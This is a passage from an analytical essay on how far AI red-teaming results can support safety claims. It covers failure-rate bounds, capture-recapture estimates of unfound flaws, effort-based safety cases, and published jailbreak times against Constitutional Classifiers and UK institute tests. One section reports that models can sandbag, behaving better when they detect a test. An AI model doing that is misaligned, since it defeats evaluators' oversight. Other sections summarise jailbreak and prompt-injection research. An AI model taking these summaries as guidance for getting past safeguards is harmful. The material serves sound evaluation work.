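Kaur analyses a real case from Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model's response was worse than a standard refusal. It collected five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half of the sampled replies to one of the four prompts were bad, so replies to the same prompt were clearly related. Four prompts out of 328 gives a range of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that cause trouble. Users receive replies, however,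 and the published figures are not enough to calculate the share of replies that are bad.

#### Tests that differ from real use

A clean run puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. If the model fails on every question about medicines and the test includes none, a million clean trials will not reveal the problem. To apply the result to real use, the company has to assume some connection between the test prompts and the prompts users send.

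Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real questions. The difference is unsurprising, since the benchmarks were designed to collect harmful requests and most people ask harmless questions.

A developer could argue that such a test errs on the safe side, because a model that refuses 520 harmful requests should have little trouble with ordinary ones. That argument is reasonable for help with crime but poor for mistaken advice, which made up a large share of the conversations that users flagged in the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues. The benchmarks might also be close to what real attackers write. Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks exists, and considers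 building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

#### Attackers who look for failures

The rule of three assumes that prompts are drawn at random, but an attacker looks for prompts that get past the safeguards and reuses them. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past, and that all such prompts rely on the same trick. A random test of 100,000 prompts would find none of them about 90 per cent of the time. Once somebody discovers the trick and posts it online, anyone who copies it will succeed on nearly every attempt.

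A low average failure rate is reassuring about accidents but much less so about deliberate misuse. For misuse, it makes more sense to estimate what share of attackers with a given skill would succeed than what share of prompts would. Fifty testers working separately provide at most 50 trials for that estimate, however many prompts they send.

#### Models that behave differently when tested

A model might also recognise that someone is testing it and behave better than usual. Kaur cites earlier research which found that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, a behaviour known as sandbagging. If the real model does this and the positive control doesn't, the control will make the red team look better than it is.

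Running more tests doesn't solve the problem if the assistant may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an assistant with the flaw has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the whole campaign as a test and behaving perfectly throughout. The chance of a clean result is then at least 20 per cent, whether the testers send 500 prompts or five million. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, so a clean result can't lower an observer's estimate of the probability of the flaw from 50 per cent to less than about 17 per cent. Making the test harder to recognise would help, as would other kinds of evidence, such as monitoring the assistant in real use.

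### Aircraft software and a million years of testing

Aviation engineers met the same problem in the early 1990s, as airliners came to depend on software whose failure could kill everyone on board. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of at least ten billion hours before failing.

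Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and the equipment was so expensive that they could rarely afford more than ten. A single failure would also give them only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Some engineers hoped to do better by recording how much more reliable a program became after each bug fix, then projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on only 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. An AI developer who fixes one jailbreak after another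 may likewise see rapid early progress, but that progress is a poor basis for predicting that serious failures will soon become extremely rare.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence. They considered testing, trends in reliability, backup systems and good engineering practice, and found that each supported only limited claims. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often fell short, by a factor of hundreds or more, of what the most critical systems needed. They describe the argument and its reception in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

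Some practitioners replied that probabilities make no sense for design faults and tempt people to fool themselves. Others said that since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators were right to approve systems without asking for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reject both replies. They argue that without probabilities, the two camps can't settle which set of practices gives better assurance. They also argue that if the evidence supports only modest confidence in a flight control system, the public is better off knowing, because a regulator can then refuse approval or openly accept a higher risk as a political decision.

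They also deny setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers often credit them with one of about 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar position, recommending statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

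Chat assistants are faster to test than flight computers because each conversation takes minutes at most and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A flight computer may handle ten inputs a second for ten hours, and testers have to run all of them to simulate one flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take only about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second.

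The difficulty then lies in judging the replies. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about the testing equipment and the method of judging more important. Suppose an AI developer runs ten million prompts and an automated judge finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the judge can't recognise the kind of failure in question, that doubt matters far more than the sample size, and another ten million prompts will not reduce it.

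### Claims that no observation could refute

The statistics limit how much a clean result can show. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that some claims about security cannot be tested by observation. He starts from much the same point as Dijkstra: a successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come.

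It follows that people can test some claims about security but not others. One successful attack on someone who uses a measure refutes the claim "This measure is enough to keep you safe." Nobody can refute "You are not safe without this measure", because that would require a system that lacked the measure and was known to be safe, and nobody can identify one. Herley had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but someone who believes that such passwords are unsafe can reply that he has been lucky so far. He argues that security advice therefore only accumulates, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no evidence can justify dropping one.

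His argument counts against both sides in the dispute over red-teaming. Any user might prove a developer wrong for saying that the assistant's safeguards are sufficient. But no number of clean campaigns can refute a critic who says that the assistant must have a serious flaw nobody has found, because the critic can always answer that the testers should have looked harder. The common claim that no model is safe without red-teaming is also impossible to disprove.

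Herley's remedy is to state the conditions and a time limit. "The assistant is secure" becomes something like "of 20 chemists with ordinary accounts and 40 hours each, none will get working instructions for this weapon". Anyone who can hire 20 chemists can check that. A claim with vague conditions can't be tested this way. If it is about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", whoever made it can always say that the attackers in the test were not motivated enough.

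One reader responded to Herley's paper in the comments on Bruce Schneier's blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), objecting that security is a matter of degree, and that a system may be safe from a neighbour but not from the US National Security Agency. Herley had considered claims of degree and found the same problem. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't prove that lifeboats are useless. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to see whether a defence works. The reader's objection is still useful, because specifying the attacker supplies one of the conditions that Herley wants people to state.

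A better objection is that evidence can make a claim less likely without refuting it. A red-team campaign that finds nothing cannot refute a critic's claim that the assistant has a particular kind of hidden flaw. But if three independent teams, each with an 80 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, all report nothing, someone who thought the flaw 50 per cent likely should now think it less than 1 per cent likely. A critic who remains as suspicious as before should explain why, perhaps by showing that the teams shared a blind spot or that the positive control was too easy. This answer to Herley requires some evidence of how good the teams are, and it does not work against the claim that the assistant has some unspecified flaw.

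Böhme accepts that any sufficiently large software system probably has exploitable flaws, and thinks that even mathematical proof can't rule them out. His best example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code to show, among other things, that it keeps data confidential. Four years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program, which the proof had not covered. Böhme notes that Herley and van Oorschot had warned, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, that nobody can rigorously prove a real system safe against every attack.

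Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net. Some fish will slip through any net, but a fisherman can study the ones that escape and improve the net. When someone discovers a flaw that a test missed, he recommends repairing the test as well as the system. If a user jailbreaks the assistant a week after a campaign that found nothing, the company should therefore block that jailbreak and also find out whether the testers never tried the approach, tried it badly, or succeeded without the judges noticing. It should then change the next campaign accordingly.

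## Estimating the flaws that have not been found

If a second red team mostly rediscovers flaws the first team found, the two teams have probably found most of what similar teams can find. If most of the flaws it finds are new, many more probably remain. Ecologists and software engineers use this kind of overlap to estimate how much a search has missed.

### Counting frogs and flaws

Suppose one red team finds 40 flaws in the chat assistant and another finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The first team found 40 per cent of the flaws that the second team found. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team's 40 flaws are about 40 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100. The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

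If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws the teams found and *m* is the number they both found, the general formula is:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Biologists call this method capture-recapture. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives the example of someone who catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them, releases them and catches 62 frogs a week later. If six of the 62 are marked, the formula gives a population of about 424. A correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, lowers the estimate to 377. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930, and the correction to Chapman in 1951.

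For the two red teams, the corrected estimate is about 97. The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the same method to count prediction markets, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 65 to 129, so between seven and 71 flaws could remain unfound. Smaller counts give even less precise estimates. If the teams had found 12 and 15 flaws with four in common, the corrected estimate would be about 41, with an interval of 19 to 62. The lower bound would be below the 23 flaws the teams had already found.

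Geer hoped the method could help answer Schneier's question of whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000.

### The chance that the next success is a new type

The Good-Turing estimate needs only one team. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Suppose a red team sorts 200 successful attacks into types and finds that 20 types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type is 20 in 200, or 10 per cent.

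This is because exactly 20 of the 200 attacks are of a type that does not appear among the other 199, so an attack picked at random has a 10% chance of being the only one of its type. The next successful attack has about the same chance of being a new type, provided that it comes from the same kind of search.

The 10 per cent could come from a single undiscovered type that accounts for a tenth of all successes, or from 10,000 types that each account for one success in 100,000, so it does not show how many types remain. The statistician Anne Chao devised a rough estimate of that number, which *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) applies to crowdsourced answers. The estimate is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If ten types occurred twice, the 20 seen once give an estimate of 20² / (2 × 10), or 20 undiscovered types. Chao found that this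 is a lower bound.

Researchers can also plot how discoveries accumulate. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), an automated attacker tries one strategy after another for each harmful goal, up to a fixed limit. The discovery curve shows the share of goals achieved as the number of strategies tried increases. A steep curve means failures appear quickly, so the curve can distinguish two systems that end with similar attack success rates.

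### Testing as species discovery

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these ideas to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find any that make other software misbehave. He treated each input as an animal caught in a rainforest and each kind of behaviour, such as a particular path through the code, as a species. He hypothesised that the rare species in a sample can indicate how many rarer ones remain undiscovered.

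Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, running a leading fuzzer called AFL for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs. This is encouraging because AFL, like a human tester, uses earlier results to choose what to try next. But fuzzers run far more tests than people do. When he wrote, Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day, and software could classify each one automatically.

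No published work appears to apply capture-recapture or the Good-Turing estimate to the findings of human red teams attacking AI models. In 2015, Geer knew of no attempt to apply capture-recapture to undiscovered security flaws, and he suggested starting with three or more independent penetration tests of the same target.

The closest work on AI does not estimate how many flaws remain unfound. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which an automated attacker succeeds. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures how varied its findings are by calculating the chance that two vulnerabilities picked at random from them belong to different categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme that received 113 jailbreak reports from human attackers, and estimates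 how many hours they worked.

A developer could try both methods with fairly little effort. Capture-recapture needs only two teams that don't share their findings with each other. Someone could make a first Good-Turing estimate by grouping the successful attacks among the 38,961 that Anthropic published in 2022.

### Why the remainder usually looks too small

Red-teaming can violate all four assumptions of the two-team formula, which are listed in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026). The population must stay the same between samples, all its members must be equally easy to catch, the captures must be independent, and nobody may mistake one individual for another.

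Flaws are rarely equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 40 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. The first team finds 24 easy flaws and 16 hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy and 10 hard. If the teams work independently, they will share about 12 easy flaws and probably no hard ones. The counts are again 40, 30 and 12, so the formula still estimates 100 flaws, but there are actually 1,040.

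Teams that share ideas make the number of undiscovered flaws look smaller still. If both had read the same collection of jailbreaks and therefore had 24 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 50, with only four left to find. The estimate can also be too high. If the company told one team to concentrate on fraud and the other on weapons, they might have only four flaws in common, and the estimate would rise to 300.

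Software engineers have studied these problems in inspections, where several people check the same document or code for defects. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method was first used in this field in 1992. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were much too low.

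Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute low estimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. The correction they propose, based on past experience, improved the estimates in their experiment. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to adjust its estimates using errors from other inspections and found both theoretical and empirical limits to this approach. AI developers have even less to base a correction on, since nobody knows the true number of flaws in a released model.

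The corrected formula can also mislead when one team is weak. In *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer of a document found no defects and another found 12. The corrected formula gives a total of 12, which implies that no defects were left to find, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about what the other missed.

### What counts as one flaw

Two conversations may count as revealing the same flaw or two different ones, depending on how finely the company classifies flaws. If it counts flaws as the same only when the prompts are nearly identical, the two teams might have one flaw in common, and the formula would give a total of 1,200. If it merges the same findings into broad categories, one team might have ten categories and the other nine, with eight in common. The formula would then give a total of about 11, all of which the teams have already found.

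Flaws have no natural unit for counting. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, identifies 2,521 attack groups but has only 507 categories at the most detailed level of its classification. It describes its main categories as "design choices, not natural kinds". *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how many components two jailbreaks share, rather than labeling them strictly "same" or "different", and gives less weight to near-duplicates. Its result still depends on what counts as a component.

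The judge's mistakes particularly affect the Good-Turing estimate, because a false alarm can easily look like a new type. If ten of the 20 one-off types were really refusals that the judge misread, correcting them would lower the estimate from 10 to about 5 per cent. Such errors can be common. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two audits in which only an estimated 60 and 48 per cent of the successes that an automated judge recorded for human-written jailbreaks were real.

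### Fixes and updates

Developers usually fix flaws between campaigns, so a second team can't rediscover them. Geer describes a method for this situation, using the example of removing frogs from a pond instead of marking them. If two equally thorough hunts catch 78 frogs and then 57, the drop shows how much the first hunt reduced the population. The estimated starting population is the first catch squared, divided by the difference between the catches, or about 290 frogs.

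If the company fixes the first team's 40 flaws and an equally good team then finds 30, the estimate is 40² / (40 − 30), or 160 flaws at the start, with 90 left once the company fixes those 30 too. The estimate is very sensitive to luck. If the second team found 35, the starting estimate would rise to 320, and if it found 40 or more, the formula would give no usable estimate.

It also assumes that each fix removes one flaw and does nothing else. But a fix may block several related flaws, including undiscovered ones, and retraining may introduce new ones. The finding that identically trained models break on different jailbreaks suggests that even repeating the same training could change which flaws a model has.

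### Attackers who search differently

An estimate based on testers' findings predicts what similar testers would find if they carried on. If one crowdworker repeats a successful trick another 100 times, the Good-Turing estimate drops from 10 per cent (20 in 200) to about 7 per cent (20 in 300). This may be a fair prediction for the next attack by that crowd, but it gives no reassurance about a criminal who uses another language or attacks through uploaded files.

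Developers could instead use attacks they observe after release, but those may not be a representative sample either. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a personal essay with a simple mathematical model, argues that attackers may save their best methods for more capable AI models. The essay offers no direct evidence that they do, but the argument is plausible.

### Forecasting rare failures

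A test with no failures provides no overlap or one-off types to count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from such a test by estimating how close each query came to causing a failure. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, but a single attempt would probably look safe.

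A larger set of queries is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to shrink toward zero by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and one in 60 among 100,000. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

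To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one particular harmful answer, because this took much less computation than collecting many replies to every query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

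The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more. A simpler statistical method did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries. As with repeated attempts at a single prompt, this chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one on its own.

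These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a clean test is large enough, but they assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Their largest forecasts were for about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, whereas popular models receive billions. A company could send each of a human red team's failed prompts hundreds of times and make a forecast from the results, but the prompts in a human campaign are not the independent sample that the method requires.

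*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* forecasts attack success from the difference in ability between attacker and target. In more than 500 pairings of AI models, success fell sharply once the target became more capable than the attacker. The paper suggests that human red-teamers may become ineffective against future models. If so, they would find fewer flaws, and estimates based on their findings would fall even if a stronger AI attacker could still break the model.

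### What a limited search cannot reveal

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why more data of the same kind may not solve these problems. Suppose testers repeat the same search, and each flaw has its own fixed chance of turning up each time. They will eventually find every flaw except those whose chance is zero. The paper proves that testers can't generally determine from a limited number of searches what share of all the flaws this procedure can ever find.

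The table shows the average number of different flaws found when two of the paper's examples are applied to a system with 1,000 flaws. In the first, every flaw has some chance of being found, though for some it is tiny. In the second, 526 flaws each have a 19 per cent chance of being found per search, and the other 474 have no chance.

| Searches | All 1,000 flaws can turn up | Only 526 flaws can turn up |
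|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 181 | 181 |
| 5 | 353 | 343 |
| 10 | 516 | 462 |
| 100 | 903 | 526 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 526 |

In both cases, two searches find on average 100 flaws each, 19 of which are on both lists. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 526 in both cases, which is the correct limit in the second but only about half the limit in the first. New discoveries also become rarer in both cases, so a flattening discovery curve does not show that a search is almost complete.

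A hundred searches would distinguish these two cases, but others are much harder to tell apart. Suppose that in one case half of all flaws can never be found, while in another each flaw in that half has a one in a million chance of being found per search. For a randomly chosen flaw, the probability of any particular set of results from 1,000 searches differs by at most 0.05 percentage points between these cases. Yet searching would eventually find every flaw in the second case and only half of them in the first.

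The paper is purely mathematical and assumes that testers keep repeating the same procedure. A tester with a new method could easily find a flaw that the old procedure had no chance of finding, but the old procedure's results would not have shown how many such flaws existed. The paper advises against describing a count of findings as a fraction of all unknown vulnerabilities unless the full set is known.

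### Attack spaces that keep growing

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, begin with a more hopeful result. They prove that a developer who keeps testing and repairing a system will eventually block every attack in a finite attack space, under three conditions:

- every unblocked attack always has at least some fixed chance of discovery
- every discovery leads to an effective repair
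- later updates preserve earlier repairs

For example, if there are 60,000 possible attacks and in each round testers have at least a 1 per cent chance of finding any given unblocked attack, about 1,400 rounds are enough to block them all with 95 per cent probability.

Testers can fix all the attacks sooner if each repair blocks a whole family of them. If testers find one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round and fix only that attack, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to fix them all. If the attacks belong to 100 families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, they need only about 520.

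The result changes if the attack space keeps growing, for example because the model can hold ever longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack will still eventually be blocked, but there may never be a time when all of them are. Similarly, a developer who works through an endless list of attacks, blocking one a day, will eventually block each one but will always have infinitely many left.

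The three conditions are hard to meet even for a finite attack space. Majumdar and Chavan cite research showing that further training can undo a model's safety training, which would violate the third condition. Developers also can't verify from a limited number of tests that every attack has a chance of being discovered, as the example of the one-in-a-million flaws shows.

### Claims the estimates could support

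These estimates are most useful for effort claims, because a company can use them to predict what more of the same effort would find. The second team found about 30 per cent of the estimated total. If about 42 flaws remain, an equally good third team should find about 13 of them. The company can check this prediction by hiring a third team. If that team finds 30 new flaws, the estimate was probably too low, and the company has good reason to keep searching.

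A company making a rate claim could use the method of Jones and colleagues to extend a result from a small test to more queries from the same source, as long as it also reported the likely error. The Good-Turing estimate can't support a rate claim, because a 10 per cent chance that the next success is of a new type does not measure how often attacks succeed.

If a company claims to have covered every item on a list, it could have two teams test each item and report how much their findings overlap. Little overlap on an item such as fraud would indicate that the testing of that item was incomplete.

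Even if red teams find mostly the same flaws, this does little to support a claim of comprehensive coverage, because an estimate that no flaws remain applies only to flaws that such teams could find.

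## Measuring safety by the effort an attack takes

A bank's safe is good enough if burglars need longer to open it than they have before the guards arrive. Defenders of human red-teaming can similarly accept that the chat assistant has undiscovered flaws, and still claim that finding one would take more effort than the attackers in the threat model are able or willing to make. Skilled testers who record their hours can provide better evidence for this claim than a fixed list of prompts.

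Most published results are about universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests of a given kind. Someone using an assistant to plan a serious crime would usually need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is much less useful.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out the full argument for an imaginary developer. Three of the six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They argue that the developer's assistant, with its safeguards in place, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attacker in their threat model is a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

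The developer first measures the effort an attack takes. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer on a scale from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). A curve for each tester then shows how many requests the tester had gotten the model to fulfill after a given amount of time.

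If the developer kept banning testers, they would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them, without actually doing so, and adds the time they would have needed to replace the account to their total. A second team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts.

The next step is to convert time into harm, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

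annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage done by a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the annual harm with and without the assistant available, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

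The red team's results affect *p*(*t*). Suppose that an attacker makes *Q* requests per day when there are no safeguards, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then:

*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*

In this model, safeguards make each stage of an attack take longer, and some attackers give up before they reach the end, but no safeguard makes an attack impossible.

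### An example with 50 attackers

Suppose that 50 people a year try to use the chat assistant to commit a particular serious crime, and that each success does $10 million of damage. An attacker who gets good answers to 100 questions becomes 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, while one who gets fewer gains nothing. Without safeguards, an attacker who asks five questions a day gets the 100 answers in 20 days. The table compares three versions of the assistant, assuming that attackers work eight hours a day and are exactly as good at evading safeguards as the red team. All the figures are invented.

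| Safeguards | Red-team hours to get past them for all 100 questions | Total days for an attacker | Attackers who persist that long | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 40 per cent | $20 million |
| Weaker | 320 | 60 | 10 per cent | $5 million |
| Stronger | 800 | 120 | 2 per cent | $1 million |

If the company has set a limit of $2 million a year, it can release only the version with the stronger safeguards. This argument can hold even though the testers got all 100 answers from that version too, but it depends on a reliable estimate of how long they took.

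This method also needs a reliable estimate of how long attackers persist, which red-teaming cannot provide. If 10 per cent of attackers, instead of 2 per cent, kept going for 120 days, the version with the stronger safeguards would add $5 million of harm a year and fail. Clymer and colleagues take such figures from surveys of experts on the threat, and they describe their model as a toy with "highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose pessimistic values for all of them. They also warn that a developer who is pessimistic about everything will end up "crying wolf".

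The calculation is still useful when the figures are this uncertain, because the company has to write them down. A critic who thinks attackers are more patient than the company assumed can change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic has run some of the largest trials of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's replies to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tested an early version with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It ran the bounty with HackerOne, a firm that specialises in such programmes.

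The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak that would draw out detailed answers to ten questions. An automated judge compared each reply with a list of the harmful information that a full answer would contain. Anthropic estimated the hours worked by dividing its usage logs into blocks of time, and checked the estimate against a survey of the participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the programme ended without a universal jailbreak after an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

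The rule of three works for hours as well as for prompts, provided that a universal jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any hour. On that assumption, 4,720 hours without one imply that finding one takes at least about 1,600 hours on average, at 95 per cent confidence. If the testers really worked only 3,242 hours, the lower bound falls to about 1,100 hours. Both figures are well above the 800 hours that made the invented assistant acceptable. But the assumption is generous, because a beginner is much less likely to find a jailbreak in the first hour than an expert is in the hundredth.

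A public trial in 2025 then produced a universal jailbreak. This disproves any claim that none existed, but finding one could still take a long time. Even if it took 1,600 hours on average, a crowd of 1,000 people working two hours each would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one. A lone criminal may be unable to put in 1,600 hours, but the public can do so in a weekend.

Anthropic has continued to develop the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) credits HackerOne's attackers, the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI with red-teaming various versions.

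### How long the UK institute's testers take

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute usually succeed in breaking the systems they test, so the institute reports how long attacks take rather than tests in which no attack succeeded. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

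Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave more attack times in a talk. The table combines the figures from Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, with a later result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| What the institute attacked | Approximate time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| The earlier of two models released six months apart | 10 minutes |
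| The later of the two | 7 hours |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Safeguards against other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| The latest models from different companies | 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, safeguards against cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The differences between types of request matter most to someone reading a system card. Companies have focused on a few of the most dangerous subjects. As Davies explained, a model can therefore look robust in its system card and then embarrass its developer within days, when people post its toxic output online. The time an attack took to get help with biological weapons shouldn't give anyone confidence that the model will resist requests about fraud or harassment.

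He also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. He attributed the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break, and has to measure the effort again for its next model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than models that companies keep on their own computers.

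A 40-fold increase in six months is good evidence that developers can make attacks take more effort. But seven hours is one working day, a small delay for an attacker who is as skilled as the institute's testers and willing to spend two weeks. The novice in the threat model might take far longer, but he would have to be more than 100 times slower than the institute's experts to need the 800 hours in the hypothetical example. Nobody has published a measurement of how much slower novices are.

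The time needed to develop a jailbreak hasn't clearly increased since then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after targeted red-teaming on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. In six hours, the UK institute developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final fix.

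The same thing seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card on its blog, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

These times are hard to compare across years because the attackers improve too. If the institute's team is now twice as good as it was in 2025, a constant six hours would mean that the safeguards are also twice as hard to break. But if the attackers a company is trying to keep out have improved at the same rate, the company would be no better protected against them than before.

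### Defences that had looked nearly perfect

Human testers have also helped check whether safeguards work as well as reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read. Researchers from several laboratories attacked these defences with three kinds of software and also organised human attackers. The human attackers defeated defences with near-perfect reported scores.

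The title means that an attacker sees the defence before choosing how to attack it. A designer who tests a new defence only against known attacks learns that those attacks no longer work, but little about how many hours somebody would need to find a new one. The paper's results are the best experimental support for using red-teamers who adapt their attacks to the defence. They are also a reason to distrust a weak campaign that finds no successful attacks, since the defences in the paper had looked safe until stronger attackers tried them.

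### Claude Fable 5 after its clean result

The argument was tested publicly in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with classifiers to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. When a classifier detects a request on a restricted subject, an older, weaker model answers instead.

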